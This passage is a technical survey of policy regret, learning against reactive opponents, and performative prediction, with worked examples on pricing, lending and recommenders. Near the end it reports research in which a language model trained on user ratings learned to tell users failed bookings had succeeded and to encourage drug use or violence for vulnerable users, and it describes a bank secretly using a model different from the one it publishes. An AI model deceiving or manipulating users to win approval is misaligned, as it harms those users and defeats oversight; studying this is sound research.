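A similar argument works for policy regret if the environment remembers only the last m actions. After the learner has played y for m rounds in a row, everything that affects the next loss is the same as if it had played y from the start, so f_t(X_1, …, y, …, y) equals f_t(y, …, y). Arora, Dekel and Tewari use this equality in their proofs. For the newsletter, m is 1, so the second plain issue in a row gets the same response as if every earlier issue had been plain. For the shop, the equality first holds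 on the third fair day. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) builds the same idea into its benchmark, which pairs each candidate policy with the response the opponent settles into once the learner has repeated that policy m times.

Repeating y reveals the counterfactual only for the rounds in which the learner is playing y, so if the environment also drifts, the results may not hold later. Repetition can also do harm, since the newsletter has to annoy its subscribers to find out how they respond to repeated clickbait. If the learner's earlier actions have permanent effects on the environment, even a very long run of y may reveal little about what would have happened had the learner played y from the start.

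In some physical systems, the counterfactual can be calculated without an experiment. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) considers systems that follow known linear equations but are subject to unpredictable disturbances. For example, suppose a room keeps 90% of its warmth each hour, measured in degrees above the outside temperature, and the heater adds 2 degrees. If the room was at 10 degrees and is now at 12, the equations account for 11, so something else, perhaps sunshine, must have added 1. Once the disturbances are known, an engineer can calculate what the temperature would have been under any other heating policy. This requires known equations and disturbances that don't react to the heating. Operators have no such equations for customers and drivers, so they have to estimate or test how those people respond.

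The objection therefore shows that policy regret can be hard, and sometimes impossible, to measure, but not that external regret can replace it. The shop can easily calculate its external regret once it knows what its customers would pay, but that figure would still be a bad guide to pricing.

### Benchmarks beyond constant actions

Both regrets, as defined above, compare the learner with a single action played in every round, which can make the benchmark too weak. Suppose the navigation app must recommend the same road, A or B, to every driver. The two roads are equally slow once traffic responds, so an app that always recommends A has zero policy regret. Alternating between the roads would not help. Spreading drivers evenly across them would, and the app's regret is zero only because that option is not on its list of actions.

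Adding the even spread to the list solves that problem, but in other cases the best policy has to respond to what happens. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier work on policy regret in games for comparing the learner only with constant actions, and propose a broader measure called Repeated Policy Regret. A strategy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. If π is the learner's strategy, σ stands for the opponents' strategies, and J_T is the learner's expected total loss over T rounds, then

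Repeated Policy Regret = J_T(π, σ) − min_π′ J_T(π′, σ)

The alternative strategy π′ may react to the history of play and change over time. The opponents keep the same rules σ, but their actions may differ because they are responding to a different history. The set of alternatives must be limited, since no learner can do as well as every possible strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players have a Repeated Policy Regret of at most 0.4 each, however long the game lasts. A player who defects before the last round gains 0.4 immediately but loses at least 0.6 in the next round, when the opponent defects in return. The opponent can't retaliate after the last round, so the best alternative is to cooperate until then and defect at the end, which is not a constant action.

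However, a benchmark that reacts is not always stronger than a constant one. Engineers usually compare a controller with the best linear feedback rule, which multiplies the current state of the system by a fixed number to get the next input. Hebbar and Langbort (2025) argue in *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* that such rules can be highly suboptimal when the costs are general convex functions, and propose the best fixed input as a benchmark instead. Suppose the heated room starts at 0 degrees with no disturbances, and the occupants want it at 20. A heater that adds 2 degrees every hour eventually holds the room at 20, but a linear rule multiplies 0 by a fixed number and never turns the heater on. A controller could therefore match the best linear rule and still leave the room at 0 degrees.

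Another difficulty is that policy regret compares the learner with a strategy followed from the first round, whereas a learner may have to make mistakes in order to learn. Consider an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. A learner that defects once while exploring can never again get more than 0.2 per round, and its policy regret keeps growing by about 0.4 per round, because constant cooperation from the start would have earned 0.6. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) defines "open-ended regret", which instead compares the learner with what the best strategy on a given list could guarantee after the worst possible history. If the list contains constant cooperation and constant defection, that guarantee is 0.2 per round here, so a learner that settles on defection has zero open-ended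 regret. This is a fair measure of how well the learner adapted after its mistake, but it leaves out the 0.4 per round it lost by making the mistake.

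## What can be guaranteed against an opponent that reacts

A learner has to make its first move before it has learned anything, and in some environments one bad move does permanent damage. Arora, Dekel and Tewari used this to prove that no learner can have low policy regret in every environment that reacts to it. Any useful guarantee therefore has to assume limits on how the environment reacts.

### One mistake is enough

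The proof in Arora, Dekel and Tewari works for any learner, randomised or not:

1. The adversary knows the learner's program, so it knows how likely each first action is. Let y be the most likely one and p its probability. With k actions to choose from, p is at least 1/k.
2. Every action has a loss of 0 in round 1. If the learner's first action was y, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0 forever.
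3. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). Any action other than y, played throughout, would have lost nothing. The policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T.
4. The external regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round, so switching in a single round would never have helped.

With two actions and a million rounds, the learner's expected policy regret is at least about 500,000. Having more actions doesn't help. If the learner has ten actions, an adversary that punishes every first action except the one the learner is least likely to choose has at least a 90% chance of punishing it.

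The proof does not depend on what the learner does after round 1, so a better update rule or full feedback would not change the result. If an exchange permanently closes the account of a trading program that breaks its rules, the program cannot learn those rules by trial and error. Designers have to use what they know in advance to prevent irreversible mistakes, for example by removing the dangerous action from the list of available actions.

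An algorithm can also do badly when its mistakes are reversible. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an adversary that runs its own copy of EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm, on the learner's record, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. If the learner uses EXP3 too, it ends up choosing at random, and with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. A learner that stuck to one action would lose less and less per round, because the adversary's copy would give that action a lower and lower probability. EXP3 never stays with one action long enough to benefit from this.

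### Staying with an action for longer

Mini-batching addresses this weakness by slowing a learner down. It takes any base algorithm that has a bound on external regret, such as EXP3, and a batch length τ that is greater than the environment's memory m. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of a batch, ask the base algorithm for an action.
2. Play that action for τ rounds without telling the base algorithm anything.
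3. Give the base algorithm the average loss over the batch, as if a single round had passed, and let it update.
4. Start the next batch.

Batching helps in the newsletter example, where clickbait makes subscribers delete the next day's issue. An algorithm that updates daily finds no difference between plain and clickbait subject lines. With 100-day batches, the average loss is at least 99.1% for a clickbait batch and at most 10.9% for a plain batch, even one that follows clickbait.

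Let R(J) be the bound on the base algorithm's external regret over J rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that the policy regret of the mini-batched version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Each term has a simple source:

- The base algorithm plays one round per batch, or T/τ rounds in all, so its regret is at most R(T/τ). Its losses are averages over τ real rounds, so the real regret is τ times as large.
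- The base algorithm's benchmark switches one batch to y and leaves the earlier batches as they were. During the first m rounds of the batch, the environment is still reacting to those earlier actions, which can make y look worse by up to 1 per round. After that, the environment reacts as if the learner had always played y. The error is at most m per batch, or Tm/τ in total.
- Fewer than τ rounds may be left over at the end, and each can add at most 1.

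The table gives the bound for a million rounds when R(J) = √J and m = 1.

| Batch length τ | τR(T/τ) | Tm/τ | Leftover rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 10 | 103,172 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33,623 |

Batches must be long enough that reactions to earlier actions don't distort too many of the averages, but short enough that the base algorithm gets enough updates. A length of 100 is close to the best choice and gives a bound of 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The base algorithm alone would have a bound of 1,000 against an oblivious adversary. With batches of about T^(1/3) rounds, the first two terms both grow like T^(2/3), while the oblivious bound grows like √T. For EXP3 with two actions, the bound is about 43,000.

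The learner doesn't need to know m as long as its batches are longer than m, but without that knowledge the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. If it knows m, it can leave the first m losses of each batch out of the average and choose a better batch length. Raising m from 1 to 27 then roughly triples the bound instead of multiplying it by 14. The method can also handle some drift. If the base algorithm can compete with a benchmark that changes its action s times, the mini-batched version can too, with at most sτ added to the bound.

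### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether a better algorithm could bring regret back down to order √T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do so under bandit feedback, even if the environment reacts only by adding 1 to the loss whenever the learner switches actions.

The proof uses two actions. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk, moving up or down each round by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. The loss of action 2 follows the same walk but is either always higher or always lower by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million rounds. A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, which looks the same in both cases. It learns about the gap only by switching, and each switch measures the gap with noise from a random step about 100 times as large. It therefore needs on the order of 10,000 switches to find the better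 action, which add about 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it may well spend half its time or more on the worse action, which adds 5,000 or more. Both amounts grow like T^(2/3).

The lower bound matches mini-batching only in its rate of growth. The theorem guarantees a regret of at least T^(2/3)/40, which is 250 for a million rounds, so there may be room for much better algorithms at realistic scales. The proof also has to let losses drift, because a random walk eventually leaves any fixed range. *Bandits with switching costs* (Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres, 2014) established the rate for losses within a fixed range.

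Full feedback makes switching costs easier to handle. A learner that sees both losses every round can measure the gap between them without switching, and algorithms that seldom switch achieve √T regret. But full feedback shows only the losses the other actions would have incurred in this round, given the learner's actual past. Feng and Loh (2018) exploit this limitation in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*. In their construction, the learner's loss in each round is the loss that a sequence much like the random walk assigns to its previous action, plus 1 if it has just switched. Full feedback therefore shows the loss for staying and that same loss plus 1, so the learner gets no information about the action it didn't play in the previous round. The problem becomes as hard as a bandit problem, although the losses depend on only one past action.

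The table summarises the rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

| Environment | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a charge for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Reacts to the last m actions (m ≥ 1) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Better information can restore √T even when the environment has memory. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite an algorithm that achieves it when the learner is told the environment's whole reaction rule after each round, including its response to histories that never happened. The guarantee can be weaker when the learner has less information. In some problems, the learner cannot see an action's loss by taking it and has to find out another way, such as by paying for a survey. For these, Feng and Loh's version of mini-batching guarantees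 only T^(3/4).

The lower bound for switching costs also depends on losses that drift over time. If each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a learner with switching costs can keep its regret very close to √T under bandit feedback. It needs only on the order of log log T switches, so they add little to its regret.

### Opponents that let a learner recover

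Mini-batching requires an environment whose responses depend only on the last m rounds. This rules out permanent penalties and reputations that build up over years.

A weaker requirement lets the environment react to everything the learner has ever done, as long as the learner can eventually repair the damage from its mistakes by behaving well. Arora, Dekel and Tewari discuss two earlier papers that rely on this kind of recovery. *On the possibility of learning in reactive environments with arbitrary dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) proves that a learner can do well in the long run if the environment allows rapid recovery. But its algorithm is computationally intractable, and its result does not establish how long the learning takes. *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2006) assumes that a learner can find out the true value of any constant action,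 at any point, by repeating it for long enough. This assumption holds for a navigation app if drivers come back after a month of good advice, but not if they delete the app after one bad trip.

### Games with many situations

In many problems, a learner chooses a policy that says what to do in each situation. Theorists often model these problems as Markov games, in which the players' joint actions determine which situation, or state, comes next. Suppose a game has 10 states and lasts 5 steps, and the learner has 2 actions at each step. Fixing an action for every state at every step takes 50 binary choices, so there are 2^50 such policies, or about a quadrillion.

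Nguyen-Tang and Arora study learners that play such a game for T episodes while the opponent responds to their policies. An opponent with unlimited memory can again force linear policy regret, by remembering the learner's policy from the first episode. In Markov games, limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to prevent high regret. Even an opponent that ignores the learner can force regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode, if it can change how it plays arbitrarily between episodes.

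Even if the opponent follows one fixed rule and responds only to the learner's current policy, its responses to two nearly identical policies may have nothing in common. The learner may therefore have to try almost every policy. Regret then grows at least in proportion to the number of policies or the number of episodes, whichever is smaller. With 2^50 policies, that means it grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes.

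Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies do the same thing in some state at some step, a consistent opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the example, the learner has to learn only 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses instead of a quadrillion. If the opponent also has 2 actions, the main term of the bound on policy regret is about 500√T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Over a million episodes, this averages 0.5 per episode, compared with a maximum reward of 5. For opponents that also remember earlier policies, the bound still grows like √T, but it is larger, and it increases further if some states are hard to reach.

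These rates are better than the T^(2/3) lower bound but don't contradict it, because here the rewards don't drift and the opponent's rule never changes. The learner can therefore explore in a few long blocks and lose little by switching. This resembles the case of independent losses with switching costs.

Consistency is a stronger assumption than it seems, because self-interested opponents usually look ahead. This weakens Nguyen-Tang and Arora's argument that consistency is natural for such opponents. A driver deciding at one junction whether to take the motorway cares about the toll at the next. If two toll policies agree at the first junction but differ at the second, that difference should affect the driver's choice at the first, which consistency doesn't allow. Consistency also excludes a rival that retaliates in one market for a price cut in another.

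In 2026, Arora extended the theory to games in which the players see only partial signals of the state. The algorithm picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable model that fits the data. It plays this policy for a few episodes to let the opponent adjust, discards the data from those episodes, and keeps playing the policy for a set number of episodes, which doubles each time. If the new data contradict the model, the algorithm stops early and chooses again. Without this early stop, it could keep playing a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of all episodes.

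Policy regret again grows like √T. The bound also depends on the Eluder dimension d, which measures how many policies a learner may have to try before it can predict the results of the rest. Arora proves that, up to constants, no algorithm can do better than √(dT), even if the players see everything and the opponent never reacts.

The result replaces consistency with the assumption that a small change in the learner's policy, as the opponent sees it, changes the opponent's response only slightly. This excludes opponents with sharp thresholds, such as a rival that tolerates discounts of up to 10% but starts a price war at 11%. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state within a few steps. Even then, finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general, so the theorem shows how much data a learner needs but gives no practical method for large games.

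Arora's framework does not require a sharp limit on the opponent's memory. In a million-episode game where the influence of past policies fades by 10% per episode, the learner can treat the opponent as remembering only the last 146 or so episodes, but it has to wait longer after every change of policy.

### Opponents that store the past in their own moves

Limits on an opponent's memory are harder to state when it can see its own past moves as well as the learner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who never forgives a defection only has to look back one round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in that round and defects otherwise, so its own defections serve as a record that someone defected earlier.

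Liu and colleagues use this idea to show when low Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the learner with strategies that may themselves react, is impossible. They give the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma two extra opening moves. In round 2, the opponent copies the learner's opening move if it opened with the first of these, and does the opposite if it opened with the second. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move. The opponent knows the learner's program, so it picks the opening that makes permanent defection at least 50% likely. One of two constant strategies, always cooperating or always defecting, would have led the opponent to cooperate permanently, but the learner has to move before it can tell which. Its regret therefore grows linearly, even though the opponent never looks back more than one round.

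Two limits on the benchmark can be proved with a game in which the learner guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show. The opponent can always show the side that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average. A benchmark chosen in hindsight is right every time if it may change its guess every round, and no learner can match that. The benchmark must therefore change slowly. It also must not have perfect memory, because a fixed rule could then count the rounds and follow instructions such as "guess heads in round 17", which would again make it right every time.

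Liu and colleagues also show that low regret is possible under somewhat stronger conditions. One of their algorithms requires the influence of old events on all players to fade exponentially. Its regret grows roughly like T^(4/5) if the total change in the benchmark's strategy is bounded and the learner has a subroutine for solving a difficult optimisation problem. However, the proof only works if memory fades so fast that the opponent barely reacts. In a two-player game, an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time after one history has to cooperate between about 66% and 74% of the time after every other history, so the proof doesn't come close to covering tit-for-tat.

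Another of their algorithms allows much stronger reactions. It requires players to base each move on only a fixed number of recent rounds and to give every action some minimum probability. The resulting random moves gradually erase any information that players carry forward through their own actions. A tit-for-tat player who makes a random move 1% of the time qualifies, although a strict one does not. The opponents' strategies must also change slowly on average over the whole game. Tit-for-tat meets this condition because its strategy stays fixed even when its moves change every round. A firm may suddenly replace its pricing software once, but it can't keep doing so every month. If the total change in strategies stays the same, the number of rounds needed to get average regret below ε grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the regret takes 16 times as many rounds.

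### Opponents that are learning too

If the opponent is itself a learner, its algorithm may limit how it reacts. For two stable learners with low external regret, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that each player's policy regret is at most

R(T) + ‖P‖S(T)

where R(T) is the player's external regret, S(T) is the most that changing the last m moves can shift an algorithm's probabilities, added up over all rounds, and ‖P‖ measures the size of the payoffs. For exponential weights and EXP3, S(T) is m√T. In a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with m = 10, policy regret therefore exceeds external regret by at most about 12,000, or 0.012 per round.

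Liu and colleagues object that assuming stability removes most of the reaction that policy regret was meant to capture. The assumption excludes tit-for-tat, for example.

The theorem also uses a narrower definition of policy regret, which changes only the learner's last m actions before each round instead of its whole past. This matters a lot when the opponent learns slowly. Suppose a buyer must choose a small or large order before seeing the day's price, and prefers the large order only if the price is low. The seller earns the following amounts.

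| Price | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The high price earns the seller 0.2 more than the low price, whatever the buyer orders. If both sides use exponential weights, the seller therefore learns to charge the high price, the buyer learns to place small orders, and the seller earns about 0.4 per round. Cutting the price for only ten rounds would have earned about 0.2 per round, because the buyer would hardly have adjusted. By the narrower definition, the seller has almost no regret. But if the seller had charged the low price from the start, the buyer would have learned to place large orders, and the seller would have earned about 0.8 per round. The seller's policy regret over the whole game is therefore about 0.4 per round.

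Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that if both players have low policy regret in the narrower sense, play approaches the set of what they call policy equilibria. In a policy equilibrium, each player follows a rule that responds to the other's recent moves, and neither would gain by switching to a constant action once the other's rule had responded to the switch. Low external regret leads to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Each of these is also the outcome of some policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria have outcomes that are not coarse correlated equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout are in a policy equilibrium, because a player who switched to constant defection would soon earn 0.2 per round instead of 0.6. Two players who always defect are also in a policy equilibrium, and low policy regret alone does not determine which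 of these two outcomes is reached.

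## Stable models and optimal models

External regret and policy regret have counterparts for a learner that deploys a model instead of playing an action. A bank that scores loan applicants can ask whether another model would fit its present data better, or whether another model would do better on the data that would result from deploying that model. The answers can differ if applicants react to their scores.

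### Two minimisations

*Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), the paper that founded the field, describes the environment with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. The map does not depend on earlier deployments or change over time, so the same model always produces the same distribution. This assumption suits an environment that settles soon after each deployment.

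Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. The decoupled performative risk is the expected loss of θ on the data that another model φ produces:

DPR(φ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(φ)

The performative risk PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) is a model's expected loss on the data it produces itself. "Best model" can then mean two things:

- A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ) over all θ. No other model does better on its data, so retraining returns it.
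- A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it minimises DPR(θ, θ) over all θ. Here each candidate faces the data that it would produce.

A stable model has zero external regret if the whole reaction is held fixed, as in the first column of the navigation example. An optimal model has zero policy regret, and by definition its performative risk is never higher than a stable model's. If nobody reacts, D is constant and both notions reduce to ordinary supervised learning.

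A stable model does not always exist. The drivers all take road A if its forecast share is at most 50%, and all avoid it otherwise. No forecast comes true, so refitting always changes the forecast. But 50% is still the optimal forecast under squared loss, because it is off by 50 percentage points and every other forecast is off by more.

### A bank that changes its borrowers

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells the example as a story about lending. Each applicant has a feature X that is either +1 or −1, such as whether they have a steady job. The bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the difference between applicants that exists regardless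 of the model and ε is the strength of their reaction to the model. One possible cause is the interest rate. If the bank charges more to applicants it considers risky, they become more likely to default.

The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Its expected value is the squared error of the predicted probability plus the variance of the outcome:

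DPR(φ, θ) = (θ − μ − εφ)² + 1/4 − (μ + εφ)²

With φ fixed, only the first term depends on θ, and it is zero when θ = μ + εφ. A stable model must satisfy this equation with φ = θ, which gives

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε)

To find the optimal model, set φ = θ before minimising. The performative risk is then 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², and for ε below 1/2 its minimum is at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε)

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. If the bank predicts 50% for everyone, 60% of applicants with X = +1 repay and 40% of those with X = −1 do. The table shows what happens to the first group under three other models. The figures for the second group are the mirror image, so a model that predicts 70% for one group predicts 30% for the other.

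| Model | Predicted | Actual | Squared error | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data (θ = 0.100) | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.0006 | 0.2344 | 0.2350 |
| Stable (θ = 0.133) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.200) | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2300 |

The stable model is calibrated on its own data, so its predicted probabilities match the actual rates. The optimal model overstates the first group's chances by five percentage points and understates the second group's by the same amount. These errors add 0.0025 to its risk, but they push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict and cuts the variance by 0.0047.

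An analyst who checked the optimal model against current data would want to replace it, because a model with θ = 0.15 has a lower loss on that data, 0.2275. But deploying the new model would make repayment rates less extreme, and its risk would then be 0.2313, higher than the optimal model's.

### When the stable model is the worst

The stable model in the lending example has a risk only about 1% above the optimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, and that the only stable model can have the highest risk of any model. Their example uses the loss θ²/2 − zθ, where the data point z depends on the deployed model. Let z = 0.75θ.

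The formula could describe a bus company. Let θ be the level of service, from 0 for no buses to 1 for a full timetable. Running the service costs θ²/2, and z is the revenue per unit of service, which rises with θ because people rely on buses only if they are frequent. For a fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z. A stable level of service must therefore satisfy θ = 0.75θ, whose only solution is θ = 0. With no passengers, running buses would only cost money, so the company's data support its decision to run none.

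The performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at that point, θ = 0. A full timetable would cost 0.5 and bring in 0.75. Yet a company that started with a full timetable and kept refitting to its latest revenue would cut service by a quarter each time, until almost none was left.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues do give a condition under which the two kinds of model must be close. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move, on average, per unit of change in the model. L_z limits how much the loss changes per unit of change in the data. The third, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as θ moves away from its minimum. Then

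|θ_PO − θ_PS| ≤ 2L_z ε/γ

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss exceeds the stable model's by at least γd²/2. Evaluating the optimal model on its own data instead can reduce its loss by at most L_z εd. The optimal model's final loss can't exceed the stable model's, so γd²/2 ≤ L_z εd, which gives d ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

If the bank's predictions must be valid probabilities, L_z is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.25. The actual distance is 0.067. For the buses, the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because no two levels of service are more than 1 apart. Miller and colleagues point out that L_z is large enough to make the bound uninformative in many settings.

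Good calibration doesn't prevent the problem either. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a predictor that passes a sufficiently demanding calibration test is also stable. But he constructs an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. This forecaster's risk is about 0.25, the highest possible for this event, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have a risk of 0.01.

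### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering performative risk. If φ is the current model and θ its replacement, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the new model's loss under current conditions. Lowering it is learning in the usual sense. The term in brackets is the change in loss from moving the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

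When the bank moves from the stable model to the optimal one, the first term rises from 0.2322 to 0.2367 and steering then takes off 0.0067. Steering accounts for more than the whole gain. The same holds for any improvement on a stable model, because no other model does better on its current data. (How much a firm can gain this way depends on its power to move people, which researchers call performative power.)

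Steering can be good for the people being steered. A bus company that restores a full timetable loses 0.5 on current revenue but gains 0.75 by attracting passengers, who presumably want the service. But the bank's steering makes one group of borrowers more likely to default, and both cases count only as reductions in loss.

Steering can also make evidence less reliable. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a company that has data on an app's existing users and wants to know how accurate its predictions will be for potential users. Both groups may react to the predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions look accurate in testing but fail when the app spreads. The researchers prove bounds on this error and find a trade-off between changing the world and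 learning from it, although retraining on the distorted sample can sometimes improve the bounds.

### What the optimum does to people

Compared with the stable model, the bank's optimal model raises repayment from 63.3% to 65% in the first group and lowers it from 36.7% to 35% in the second. If 80% of applicants belong to the second group, overall repayment falls from 42% to 41%. The bank's squared loss still improves, because the variance depends only on how far each group's rate is from 50%, and both rates move further away. A real bank also loses money on defaults, so it would be unlikely to use squared loss alone, but many systems do train only on prediction error.

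*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies this side effect in a simple model of forecasts and responses. In one example, a company estimates how well its drug works, and patients' belief in the drug makes it work better. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients if people had accurate expectations, and the actual cure rate is 0.75 times that figure plus 0.25 times the forecast. An honest forecast of 60% is stable. The optimal forecast is 65%, which raises the cure rate to 61.25%. Patients gain from the placebo effect, but exaggerated figures make it harder for them to find the best drug on the market.

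If the drug cures only 40% of patients, however, the same formula gives an optimal forecast of 35%, which lowers the cure rate to 38.75%. In both cases the optimal forecast is exaggerated in whichever direction makes the outcome more predictable.

The effect can also work against a system's purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students will graduate so that they can help those at risk. Schools shift help from students with high forecasts to students with low ones, which pushes outcomes away from the predictions and makes ε negative in the lending formula. With μ = 0.2 and ε = −0.5, 30% of the at-risk students graduate if there are no forecasts. The stable model forecasts 36.7%, and 36.7% graduate. The optimal model forecasts 40%, so the schools provide less help, and only 35%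 graduate. The optimal model still has the lower squared loss, because outcomes are easier to predict when more of these students drop out.

Tsoy and colleagues find that the sequence of traffic forecasts with the lowest long-run loss can make traffic swing back and forth between two roads. This can happen when the forecaster updates faster than drivers can adapt and drivers respond strongly to the forecasts.

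### Users who become easier to predict or please

A recommender system can improve its predictions by learning what people like or by changing what they like. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training would lead a system to change people's preferences. They don't consider all such influence bad. A collision alarm, for instance, is supposed to prevent the collisions it predicts. But a news site's owners who want accurate predictions of readers' clicks may not want a system that gets them by narrowing readers' interests.

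In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the right answer is 0 for both. But whenever its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the next value of the first number is exactly 0, and therefore easy to predict. A learner can thus reduce its future errors by making a bad prediction now. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each error, passed the test by not exploiting this. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, could lead to high levels of failure, even though the loss function was the same.

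Gradient descent reduces the error on data that have already arrived, which is the kind of comparison that defines stability, while population-based training compares learners after several rounds. By then, learners that have made their own data easier have lower errors, so population-based training selects for low performative risk. A company could do the same unintentionally, for example by keeping whichever recommender has the best figures after a month of live use.

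Population-based training also made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further in a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that the training method can amplify such drift, but not how large the drift is among real readers.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how well a recommender served simulated users whose preferences it influenced. They scored the same recommendations against three sets of preferences and compared ordinary training with training that penalised preference shifts.

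| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after using the recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender looks better only when judged by the preferences it helped to create. Judged by what users wanted at the start, its recommendations had slightly negative value. A platform that measures satisfaction among its current users would get only the results in the first row.

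Chatbots trained on user ratings raise a similar problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user seemed likely to reward this. It learned this behaviour even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it still treated the others properly.

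The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Only part of this is steering. The booking assistant exploited the fact that users couldn't see the error, and the therapy chatbot exploited what some users already wanted to hear. The advice on smoking is the clearest case of steering, because the model changed what users did, which changed their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic. The descriptions of their vulnerable users also hinted at gullibility, which probably made these users easier to single out than real people would be.

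The underlying incentive is real, however. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### Publishing one model and using another

In the settings discussed so far, people react to the model that the deployer actually uses. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues drop this assumption. In their framework, a bank publishes one model, θ_D, and makes its decisions with another, θ_M. It can choose the two separately, and its risk is DPR(θ_D, θ_M).

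The bank can gain from this at once. If it goes on publishing the optimal model, θ = 0.2, but secretly uses θ = 0.15, its risk falls from 0.2300 to 0.2275. It does better still by publishing a more extreme model. Suppose it tells the first group that they are certain to repay and the second that they are certain to default, which means θ_D = 0.5. Actual repayment is then 72.5% in the first group and 27.5% in the second. A secret model with θ_M = 0.225 predicts both rates exactly, and the risk is 0.1994. (The paper's own solution goes up to θ_D = 1 and a risk of 0.1275, but its published "probabilities" would then be 150% and −50%.)

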